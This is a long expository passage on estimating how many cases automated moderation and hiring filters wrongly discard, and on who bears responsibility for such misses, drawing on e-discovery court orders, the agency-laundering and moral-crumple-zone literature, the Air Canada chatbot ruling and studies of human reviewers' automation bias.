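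Small samples can be badly misleading. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example in which a search finds 1,000 relevant documents and leaves 3,000 among the 100,000 it discards, a recall of 25%. With samples of 100 documents from each pile, estimated recall averages 31%. About one time in twenty, the sample of discards contains nothing relevant and the estimate is 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search and report only the estimate have a "perverse incentive" to take a small sample, because it is less likely to include a relevant document the search missed. Requiring them to report a confidence interval as well removes that incentive.

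The sample of 3,000 adds 15% to the reviewers' load of 20,000 posts. With a fixed staff, they must leave 3,000 queued posts unread to make room, and at the queue's average precision, 900 of those would be violations. Sampling one day a week would add only about 2% to the weekly load, but daily sampling gives a tighter estimate. Seven samples with 84 errors in total would narrow the estimate to between 3,100 and 4,900 misses a day, and recall to between 55% and 66%, provided the filter and the posts stay much the same all week.

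### Why a low elusion rate can mislead

Lawyers usually choose the sample size by asking for 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2%, which requires about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes the field's "odd fixation" on one version of the figure, 2,399. For 980,000 discards, a margin of two percentage points is 19,600 posts, nearly five times the number of actual misses. According to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), quoting the margin this way leads people to think it also applies to recall. In the example above, a slightly larger sample left recall uncertain by 28 percentage points.

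A ceiling on the elusion rate can be weaker still. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the parties in James v. Cerebras agreed that the elusion rate of an AI review should not exceed 3%. Applied to the platform, that ceiling would permit 29,400 misses a day. Even a filter that put no violations in the queue would pass, because all 10,000 would be among the discards and the elusion rate would be 1%. The ceiling makes more sense for document collections where a large share is relevant, but most filters look for something rare.

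The size of the discard pile also affects the rate. Favro gave an example in the 2023 *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, written as the special master whom the court had appointed to settle disputes over documents in a patent case. Deal Genius had sampled 2,397 of roughly 590,000 discarded documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Favro estimated from this rate that the discards, which by then numbered 662,502, contained about 530 relevant documents. But one extra search for two people's names had turned up 28 relevant documents, none of them in the sample. He concluded that the low rate might be "misleading" and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another search.

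He was right about the elusion rate. The company had collected two people's entire mailboxes, including many emails outside the scope of the case, and irrelevant emails lower the rate without reducing the number of misses. But the 28 documents don't show that anything was wrong with the sample. A random sample of that size would include none of the 28 about nine times in ten, and 28 is well below the estimated 530 misses. Random sampling estimates the number of misses, but finding particular ones requires a search.

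Padding the pile of unseen cases with irrelevant ones doesn't change recall, because recall compares the misses with what the filter found. In Tremblay v. OpenAI (2024), the two sides disagreed about which measure to use. According to the law firm Sidley, the judge ordered each side to disclose its "end-to-end recall", the share of all relevant documents in the collection that its whole process identified. For a moderation filter, an end-to-end figure would also count the reports that expired before anyone reviewed them.

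### Sampling some discards more heavily

Misses aren't spread evenly among the discards. In the staffing example, reading another 20,000 posts just below the cutoff would have uncovered 1,500 of the 4,000 missed violations. The other 2,500 were scattered among 960,000 posts with lower scores. A simple random sample of 3,000 discards would include only about 60 of the 20,000 posts just below the cutoff.

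The deployer can instead sample the two groups at different rates, as Webber describes, provided it knows each post's chance of selection. Each error then counts as 1 ÷ that chance. Suppose the staff pick 1,000 posts from the band just below the cutoff (1 in 20) and 2,000 from the rest (1 in 480):

| Group of discards | Size | Sampled | Errors found | Each error counts as | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
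| Just below the cutoff | 20,000 | 1,000 | 75 | 20 | 1,500 |
| Everything lower | 960,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 480 | 2,400 |
| Total | 980,000 | 3,000 | 80 | | 3,900 |

An analyst who ignored the weights would see 80 errors in 3,000 posts and report about 26,000 misses.

For the same amount of reading, the engineers get 80 missed violations to retrain the model on instead of 12. The estimate hardly becomes more certain, because most of it comes from the five errors in the lower group. Shifting more of the sample to that group would help a little. The method works best when the model's scores indicate where the misses are. Posts in unfamiliar slang may score close to zero, so even the lowest-scoring discards need some chance of being selected.

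Random sampling is nearly useless for finding very rare harms. Suppose ten of the 980,000 discards are credible threats of violence. A daily sample of 3,000 would include one of them about one day in 33. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the staff would have to read about 254,000 posts, a quarter of all the discards. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* makes the same point about lawsuits with very few relevant documents. For such harms, a deployer can pool samples over many months or search the discards for particular words and accounts. Neither method gives a dependable estimate of how many threats were missed today, and a manager's report that the sample contained no threats is weak evidence that the discards contained none.

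### When the samplers disagree

These calculations all assume that the sample's reader judges correctly. When errors are rare, even a very good reader can distort the estimate. Wrongly flagging one harmless post in 250 would add about 12 false misses to the sample of 3,000 and double the estimate to 7,800. A second reader can quickly recheck the 24 flagged posts, but that won't find violations the first reader overlooked. Where a rule is vague, the two readers may also disagree without either being careless, as Tonneau and colleagues' annotators did.

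The reviewers working through the queue make mistakes too, so an elusion sample alone can overstate recall. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns of this and recommends also sampling what the reviewers accepted and rejected.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (2018) set out a procedure for this in an antitrust case about chicken prices. A party using a trained model had to sample 500 documents that its review had judged relevant, 500 that a human had rejected and 2,000 that nobody had read. An expert then judged all 3,000 without knowing which pile each came from. With invented results, the platform's calculation would look like this:

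| Pile | Size | Sampled | Violations according to the expert | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers found a violation | 6,000 | 500 | 475 | 5,700 |
| Reviewers cleared the post | 14,000 | 500 | 10 | 280 |
| Filter discarded the post | 980,000 | 2,000 | 8 | 3,920 |

Recall is 5,700 ÷ (5,700 + 280 + 3,920), or 58%. The procedure also separates the people's misses from the filter's, which matters when someone has to answer for them. Here the filter accounts for 93% of the misses.

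The order described recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but the parties also had to consider what the missed documents contained, since a hundred near-copies of a known email matter less than one new and damaging memo. No official body set such targets for the profession. Grossman (2021) reported in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* that nobody had yet taken on setting standards or certifying protocols.

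### Who gets to see the discards

Courts disagree about when an outsider may see the results of these tests. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes Schulte v. LinkedIn, in which an AI judge made the final decision on each document's relevance and people checked samples of its work. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, but the court refused on June 30, 2026, because the parties' agreed protocol didn't require them and the plaintiffs hadn't identified a "specific deficiency" in what LinkedIn had handed over. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* notes that only the party holding the discards can measure elusion. The plaintiffs therefore had to find evidence of missing documents elsewhere before they could see the figures that would best reveal them.

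Two days later, Judge Hixson of the same district took a different approach in the Federal Trade Commission's case against Uber. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that Uber's reviewers had marked only about 10% of documents as relevant while training a model. Uber attributed this to broad search terms, but the FTC suspected that the reviewers had defined relevance too narrowly. Judge Hixson wrote that there was "no real way to answer that question without data". He ordered Uber to hand over 300 randomly chosen training documents that its reviewers had marked as irrelevant, so that the FTC could judge them for itself. An elusion test run by Uber's own reviewers could not have settled the question, because they would have applied the same definition of relevance to the sample.

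## Who gets blamed and who escapes it

When a filter wrongly discards a case, the people affected may look for somebody to blame. The deployer can blame the software or the reviewer who made the official decision. Sometimes that is accurate, but sometimes it draws attention away from the person who chose how the filter would work.

### A department chair appoints a committee

The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe the second possibility in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, a 2019 article that they expanded into a book chapter in 2021. In their opening example, the chair of a university department controls its curriculum and wants to abolish a subject. The chair could cancel the courses but doesn't want to anger the colleagues who teach them. So the chair gives the decision to a committee and chooses members who already want to abolish the subject.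 When the colleagues complain, the chair replies that the committee decided.

The reply is true but misleading, because the chair settled the outcome by choosing the members. The colleagues will ask the committee about its deliberations, and they won't think to ask the chair why the subject had to go. On this account, an agent (a person or an organisation) launders its agency when five conditions hold:

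1. The agent is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It ensures that something else, whether a process, a person or an organisation, becomes a partial cause of what happens there.
3. It credits that other thing, openly or by implication, with morally relevant qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. By doing so, it obscures how far it caused the results itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for events for which it is responsible.

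The name comes from money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with the takings of a legitimate business.

The fifth condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. In a variation on the example, the chair still wants to abolish the subject and knows that any full committee would vote to do so, but appoints one out of a commitment to democratic governance. The first three conditions still hold, and perhaps the fourth. But the chair now has to explain only the decision to appoint a committee, which everyone can see.

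### A company says the system decided

Suppose a warehouse company receives 2,000 applications for 20 jobs and has enough recruiters to read 200. Its head of recruitment buys a filter that scores each application from 0 to 1, and sets the threshold at 0.8 because about 200 applicants score higher. The vendor warns in its documentation that the model gives lower scores to people who have been out of work for more than a year. The head of recruitment reads the warning and accepts the problem because checking those applications by hand would cost money.

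One applicant, who spent two years caring for her father, scores 0.74, and no recruiter opens her file. When she asks why, the company answers that an objective system assessed everyone in the same way and that she did not reach the required score. The five conditions apply as follows:

1. The company chooses whom to hire, so it is responsible for how it treats applicants.
2. It installed the filter, which helped to cause the rejection.
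3. It credits the filter with neutrality by calling it objective.
4. "The required score" sounds like a requirement of the job. The company actually derived it from the number of files it was willing to pay people to read, and the answer conceals that somebody knowingly accepted a penalty for career gaps.
5. The company has therefore not explained the choice that probably cost her an interview. She can dispute her score, but she doesn't know that there is a threshold to dispute.

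Small changes to the facts change the verdict:

| Change to the facts | Conditions that fail | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The company tells her about the 200-file limit, the penalty for career gaps and who accepted it | 4 and 5 | An honest account of a policy that may still be unfair |
| A staff panel with the power to reject the filter sets the threshold and publishes its reasons | 5 | Honest delegation |
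| The head of recruitment fills that panel with people who have already agreed to 0.8 | None | Laundering through people as well as software |
| Recruiters read all 2,000 files and use the scores only as a reading order | 4 and 5 | The company can truthfully say that its recruiters decided |

Laundering is a separate wrong from setting a bad threshold, because a company can be frank about an indefensible threshold or evasive about a sensible one. Rubel, Castro and Pham hold that responsible agents should be able to explain their reasons and intentions in terms that others can understand. The company could do that better with a few plain sentences about the 200 files and the career gaps than with a technical description of the model. An adequate account doesn't require it to publish the model's code.

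### Facebook, Uber and a sentencing court

In 2017, journalists at ProPublica found that Facebook's automated advertising system let them aim an advertisement at a category of users called "Jew hater". The category, which had more than 2,200 members, came from what users wrote in their own profiles. The system flagged this audience as too small and suggested further categories. Facebook then approved the advertisement with minor changes. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company had never intended or anticipated such a use.

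Rubel, Castro and Pham believe Sandberg but still consider this a clear case of laundering. Facebook had chosen to sell narrowly targeted advertising with as little human checking as possible, and its explanation drew attention to the algorithm instead of that choice. They also take Facebook's promise to fix the problem as a sign that the problem had been within its control. But promising to fix something is also a way of accepting responsibility, so the case is less clear than they suggest. Whether it counts as laundering depends on how much Facebook owed the public an explanation of its staffing.

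Their discussion of Uber distinguishes laundering from influence that a company openly acknowledges. Uber's app reminded drivers how close they were to an earnings goal, and offered them the next ride before they had finished the current one. Uber openly described both as ways to keep people driving, so neither was laundering. The app also told drivers when to expect higher "surge" fares. Drivers who responded added to the supply of cars, which made the higher fares less likely, and some arrived to find ordinary prices. Uber's chief executive at the time said that the market set the price. But Uber had designed the pricing system and used its predictions to bring drivers out, so this was laundering. A deployer that has cut its recruiting staff could make a similar excuse by telling applicants that competition was unusually strong this year.

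In a contrasting case in Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to crimes related to a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included a high-risk rating from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The judge mentioned the rating and gave him a sentence in the maximum range. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found no error, because the judge had also given independent reasons for the sentence, but it barred courts from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

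Rubel, Castro and Pham conclude that the court avoided laundering, since a judge still had to justify the sentence. They acknowledge that the judge might have relied on the COMPAS score and found the other reasons afterwards. If the judge had merely written that he agreed with COMPAS, that would have been laundering even if he had thought the case through properly.

Requiring people to give their own reasons won't work for cases the filter discards. The judge in Loomis's case could give his own reasons because he knew about Loomis's conduct and history. A recruiter who never opened an application has no independent reasons for rejecting it. Only the people who chose the filter and its threshold can explain what happened.

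### Laundering by neglect

Unlike the department chair, many deployers have no plan and leave the vendor's settings in place. Even if the head of recruitment at the warehouse company had never read the warning about career gaps and sincerely believed the filter was neutral, the rejected applicant would have received the same answer and learned just as little from it.

None of the five conditions mentions intent. Rubel, Castro and Pham say that inadvertent laundering appears compatible with their definition, but they leave open how much it matters morally. Their discussion of Facebook partly answers this. To be responsible, an agent must have access to certain information, and whatever it could reasonably have found out counts as accessible. How much agency Facebook laundered therefore depends on how far it could have foreseen the misuse.

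By that standard, the warehouse company's ignorance is a poor excuse. The company had the vendor's documentation and might well have found the problem by reading a sample of the discarded applications. A small employer whose vendor had concealed the penalty would have a much better excuse.

Still, "laundering" suggests dishonesty, and a careless company hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. It seems clearer to call its failure negligence until somebody asks for an explanation. The company then knows there may be something to explain, and if it repeats that the system decided without investigating, it is choosing to stay ignorant.

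A deployer can also buy a system that makes it impractical to give a proper answer. Houston's school district used a vendor's statistical scores to identify ineffective teachers, and dismissed between 20% and 25% of those with poor ratings in the first three years. The district told teachers that it could not correct one person's score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* classes this as laundering, and reports that a federal court agreed with the teachers that the district had violated their right to due process. A review queue can create the same difficulty, because whether someone reads a case may depend on all the others that arrived that day.

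### The nearest human takes the blame

Organisations can also escape blame when it falls on an employee who had little control over the system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her two main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained out through it. The backup supply failed too, because workers had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier.

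The operators in the control room saw many alarms but little of what was happening. No indicator showed that the backup valves were closed. The operators had no direct reading of a crucial water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted.

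Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. A presidential commission later described systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish doesn't dispute that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that this story leaves out the designers who omitted the instruments and the managers who had known about the clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running.

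The other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost some automatic protections. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, but neither pilot could tell from the controls what the other was doing. The stall alarm made things worse because it stopped at very steep angles, when the computer rejected its readings as invalid. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the alarm started again.

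These pilots had more power to prevent disaster than the operators at Three Mile Island, and Elish accepts that they should have been able to recover. French investigators listed faults in the system's feedback and the crew's training alongside the crew's mistakes, while American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft and had little practice flying by hand. Even so, American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

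In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Uber had disabled the car's built-in safety features whenever its own software was driving, and that software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Porter and colleagues report that the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and that Uber was not charged. They consider the driver negligent but object that she alone was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures.

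Sometimes the machine gets blamed instead of its operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. Its display showed that no radiation had been delivered, so technicians repeated the dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no sign of a malfunction except patients' reports of pain, and because investigators had already spent months on the causes before the story became public. She expects crumple zones to form mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. Her evidence is a handful of accidents and their press coverage. That is enough to show that the pattern exists, and experiments on blame can test how strong it is.

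### When an organisation hides behind its reviewer

An organisation launders its own agency, whereas a moral crumple zone can form without anyone planning it. The warehouse company laundered its agency without exposing any employee, because it blamed only the software. Conversely, newspapers could blame the reviewer even if a company published a frank report about its filter.

An organisation can escape blame by shifting it to its human reviewer. Suppose a platform's filter gives a violent threat a low priority. The post reaches a moderator as the 600th of her shift, without the earlier posts that would have made its meaning clear, and she clears it in 20 seconds. After an attack, the company announces that a trained human reviewed the post and made the wrong decision, and it fires her.

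All five conditions hold, with the moderator in the committee's place. The announcement implies that she had the time and information to judge properly, and it draws attention away from the company's choices about ranking, workload and what her screen showed. Rubel, Castro and Pham note that a human in the loop can be used to launder responsibility just as well as a machine can. They cite Ben Wagner's work on people in automated systems who have "responsibility but little agency" because they lack the time, training or energy to do better.

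The moderator may still deserve some of the blame if the threat was obvious. Porter and colleagues suggest asking whether the person could in practice have acted differently and whether they understood the situation well enough. They expect that the answers will often be matters of degree.

If the filter had discarded the threat, the moderator, much like the Therac-25 technicians, would have had nothing on her screen to warn her. Blaming her would be plainly unfair unless her job included checking samples of the discarded posts. It would also be less convincing, so the company would be more likely to say that the system missed the post. Whether the company blamed her or the system, its choice of threshold would remain hidden.

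However, records can make an unseen case look reviewed. In the ICO's red, amber and green example, the log would contain a human decision even for candidates the manager barely glanced at. An investigator who relied on the log could hold the manager responsible for misjudging an application the manager never read, and the employer could cite the same log as proof of careful human review.

### Whether there can be nobody to blame

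Laundering and crumple zones both assume that somebody is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. As Rubel, Castro and Pham summarise his argument, such a machine can change its own rules while it operates, so neither its makers nor its users can predict what it will do, and nobody has enough control over its actions to take responsibility for them. Matthias called this a responsibility gap. One of his examples is a robotic toy that injures a child while learning to move around a new home.

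A responsibility gap would mean that nobody is responsible, not just that the responsible person can't be found. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter that argues against Matthias, illustrates the difference with chewing gum on a pavement. A passer-by who steps in it will probably never find out who dropped it, but somebody did.

A filter might seem to create a gap in responsibility. Imagine a model starts giving very low scores to posts containing a new kind of threat, for reasons its engineers cannot reconstruct. They didn't choose this behaviour, the manager who set the threshold didn't know about it, and no reviewer saw the posts.

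The handbook chapter replies that people can be responsible for harm that they could not control when it happened. If a driver who knows he has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist, he is responsible because he knowingly took the risk. Similarly, someone who decides to use an autonomous system knows roughly what kinds of accident it can cause. For someone to be responsible, the chapter requires only that they helped to cause the harm, could weigh up the decision, and knew or should have known what might follow.

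This argument fits filters well. Every practical filter misses some cases that deserved attention, and a deployer should know that even if it can't predict which ones. But the argument can prove too much, because almost any harm is foreseeable if it is described vaguely enough. A deployer could foresee that a filter would miss some threats, but may not have been able to foresee that it would miss threats phrased in a particular way. The chapter concedes that a gap may exist where the consequences were unforeseeable.

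A deployer that never checked the items its filter discarded is responsible for errors that checking would probably have found. It deserves much less blame if it sampled the discarded items carefully and still missed an unusual threat, but it would owe people an explanation even then, because it chose to run the filter.

The chapter also argues that a gap might not be so terrible. One purpose of blame is to prevent the harm from happening again, but an engineer can repair a system even when there is nobody to punish. Another is to affirm the victim's worth, which a community can do in other ways, such as by holding a funeral. The argument about prevention is weaker for discarded cases, because an engineer can repair only the errors that somebody has found, and an organisation that expects no blame has less reason to look for them.

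Rubel, Castro and Pham leave open whether responsibility gaps exist, but they point out that claiming one can be a form of laundering. A toy manufacturer that skipped proper safety tests might say that machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have anticipated an injury. That would divert attention from its decision to sell the toy without them.

### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a mathematical case for gaps. They model groups of people and AI agents who influence one another, and they divide responsibility for each outcome into shares. A legitimate division has to satisfy four axioms:

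- *Attributability*: only those who causally affected the outcome receive a share.
- *Foreseeability*: nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- *Non-vacuity*: at least one participant receives more than a trivial share.
- *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1.

The axioms can conflict when people and AI agents form a loop in which each reacts to the other. The model measures an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. If Λ is the lowest such product in the loop, then there are joint outcomes that no participant can foresee with a probability above 1 − Λ. In a loop of n participants, the shares can therefore add up to at most n × (1 − Λ). This is less than 1, and completeness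 fails, whenever

**Λ > 1 − 1/n.**

For example, a reviewer and a filter that adjusts itself after each of the reviewer's decisions form a loop of two, so the limit is 0.5. If the filter's two numbers are 0.8 and 0.75, Λ is 0.6, which is above the limit. The reviewer and the filter can then each carry at most 0.4 of the responsibility, and the remaining 0.2 belongs to nobody. Audits can remove this shortfall only if they lead to a less autonomous filter.

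The proof also assumes that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of a human-aligned policy and an autonomous one, that the loop settles into a single stable state, and that some influence on an outcome goes together with some ability to foresee it. Tibebu and Shemtaga confirmed the predicted limit in 3,000 randomly generated systems. This checks the model's internal consistency, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show how well the model describes real deployments.

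The theorem does not apply to one-way processes, which include most filters. If a filter only scores a post and passes it to a reviewer, responsibility for the outcome can be fully assigned, however autonomous the filter is. Retraining the filter on reviewers' decisions adds feedback, but Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest that designers can avoid the problem by preventing AI agents from adapting to reviewers within the same decision period. A filter that retrains once a month would probably meet this condition.

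The axioms are open to objection even where a loop exists. If the driver with epilepsy had a 1% chance of a seizure, the foreseeability axiom would seem to limit his share of responsibility for the crash to about 1%, which few people would accept. The theorem also concerns outcomes that, by definition, nobody outside the loop affects, so it leaves out the manager who created the loop and chose its settings, an obvious candidate for the missing fifth of the responsibility. The example also gives the filter a share of 0.4, although on the prevailing view software cannot bear moral responsibility. The result is better evidence against dividing responsibility into shares capped by what each party could foresee than against holding deployers responsible.

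### Many hands

A harm may also have so many contributors that it is hard to sort out who did what, as with the shortlists at Barcelona's employment agency. In a 1996 article on computers, as Elish summarises it, Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability: many hands, software bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. One of her examples of many hands was the Therac-25, where so many programmers and executives were involved that it was difficult to identify what the key individuals had done.

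*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized near the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. Several people were therefore responsible. It was hard to establish how much each had contributed, which is a problem of evidence.

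The same is true of most filters. A good record of who made which choice would largely solve the problem of many hands, in which responsibility is spread across many people. It wouldn't help with a responsibility gap, in which no one is responsible. An organisation that mistakes the first problem for the second may therefore give up on an investigation that could have succeeded.

Laundering is also easier when many parties are involved, because each can truthfully name another cause. The deployer can say that the vendor built the model, and the vendor can say that its customers make the decisions, as the hiring-software company Workday has argued in court. Such a statement becomes laundering only when the speaker uses it to avoid explaining their own choice.

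### Air Canada's chatbot

The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a company that denied responsibility for its chatbot's answers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already travelled. Another page on the website ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the reduction and didn't get it.

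Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was, in his words, "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the argument remarkable and rejected it because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. He found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

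The same reasoning could apply to a company that says its filter rejected an applicant, since the company installed the filter and acted on its scores. But Moffatt's case was a small claim about misleading information given to a customer, not about screening people. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and could compare it with the airline's published policy. The applicant who scored 0.74 has only a letter about a required score, and she would first have to find out how the company chose that score.

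## How people judge and take responsibility behind a filter

Deployers often say that a human reviewer will catch a filter's mistakes. Critics reply that reviewers mostly go along with the machine, and that the people who set it up then escape blame. Researchers have tested both claims, but seldom with a real filter. In the usual experiment, a participant reads a case, sees a model's recommendation and decides, whereas a reviewer behind a filter never receives the cases the model wrongly discarded.

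Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, makes this point about content moderators. Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. A commission error is following a system's bad advice, and an omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alert. A wrongly discarded case leads to an omission error, but most experiments measure commission errors.

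The experiments are also rather artificial. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most writing on AI oversight is either largely conceptual or reports controlled studies of invented checking tasks. Still, if people overlook a model's mistakes in files they are reviewing, they are unlikely to find mistakes in files they were never given.

### Whether reviewers correct the model

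For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen recruited 554 people online and showed each one short profiles of 25 criminal defendants. Participants estimated how likely each defendant was to commit a crime or miss a court date if released before trial. One group saw only the profiles, while the other also saw a risk score from a model Green and Chen built to resemble those used in American courts. Courts had released all these defendants, so the researchers could check the 13,850 predictions against what the defendants did.

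They scored each prediction as

1 − (prediction − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. A 30% estimate for somebody who stayed out of trouble therefore earns 0.91. People working without the model averaged 0.756, people who saw its score averaged 0.786, and the model alone averaged 0.807. The advice helped, but participants would have done better still by copying it. Fewer than a quarter of them beat the model.

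A reviewer has to know when to overrule a model, and these participants didn't. Their ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they did. They also went above the model's estimate in 30% of their predictions about black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. The difference seems to have come from details such as prior arrests, which the model had already taken into account. The participants were members of the public, and experienced judges might do better.

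That model was reasonably accurate. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested what people do with a biased one. The researchers gave 528 people four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were black, Asian or Hispanic men, all about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so choosing three suitable candidates meant taking two from one group and one from the other. The researchers analysed 1,526 such choices across 16 occupations.

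For high-status jobs, participants who saw no recommendations favoured the white candidates 49% of the time. That share rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other candidates. When the bias was subtler and the AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, participants did so 75% of the time. Even some participants who called the recommendations poor shifted strongly towards them.

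The candidates in this experiment were equally good, so following a recommendation was a reasonable way to break the tie, and no single choice was a mistake. The result may therefore overstate how far people would follow a model that preferred a clearly weaker candidate. But bias in real hiring often affects choices between similar candidates, and a manager who fills one vacancy at a time may be unable to notice a pattern across hundreds.

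People can also trust a model too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the United States Military Academy at West Point with one from the general public. About 45% of each sample rejected correct advice, while 9.0% of one and 3.9% of the other followed incorrect advice. The experiment did not test omission errors.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts who read tissue samples were similarly stubborn. They first judged whether the share of tumour cells was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched their answer to agree with the AI only 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. These counts depend partly on how often the AI was wrong, so they don't show that the advice did more harm than good in general.

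People don't consistently defer to machines in these studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggested labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Looking for a filter's mistakes takes a lot of extra effort, because the reviewer has to leave the queue and search through unassigned cases.

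### When review works

Staff at a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a tool that scored incoming reports, and a later evaluation found that they had overridden many of its errors. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, mentions this as an exception in a mostly discouraging body of research. The staff had an advantage over most experimental participants because they knew what the caller had alleged and did not depend on the score alone.

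The study that comes closest to testing a true filter is from Denmark. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at the job portal Jobindex, Kaya's employer, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a model picked 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look at this list first or ignore it, and could search the whole database either way. They contacted about 23 people per vacancy.

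Kaya and Bogers measured how evenly the process treated men and women by dividing the share of available women who were selected by the share of available men who were selected. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and 0.8 means a woman was four-fifths as likely as a man to be selected. Recruiters looked at the model's list for 37,070 of the vacancies and skipped it for the other 21,695.

| Vacancies | Candidates | Women's selection rate ÷ men's |
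|---|---|---|
| Recruiter looked at the list | The model's top picks, if the recruiter had simply contacted them all | 0.71 |
| Recruiter looked at the list | Those the recruiter contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| Recruiter looked at the list | Those the recruiter then found by searching | 0.88 |
| Recruiter looked at the list | Everyone the recruiter contacted | 0.85 |
| Recruiter skipped the list | Everyone the recruiter contacted | 0.81 |

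Recruiters improved on the model when they chose from its list, and improved further when they searched beyond it. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and the model together produced the most even results, and that looking at the list first improved the later searches.

The second conclusion is shakier because recruiters chose when to use the list, partly according to the industry and how hard the vacancy looked, so the two groups of vacancies may have differed from the start. The ratio also compares all women with all men whose CVs were online, whatever their qualifications, so a figure below 1 doesn't prove unfair treatment. The comparison between the list and the later searches is more convincing because it concerns the same 37,070 vacancies.

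Jobindex's model left out nearly everyone in the database, but recruiters could still find anyone it had left out, and they routinely did. With most hiring filters, recruiters have no practical way to do this and aren't told to try. The Danish result is evidence for giving reviewers access to the candidates a filter leaves out, and time to look through them. It is little evidence about reviewers who see only the candidates the filter passes.

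### Cigna's doctors

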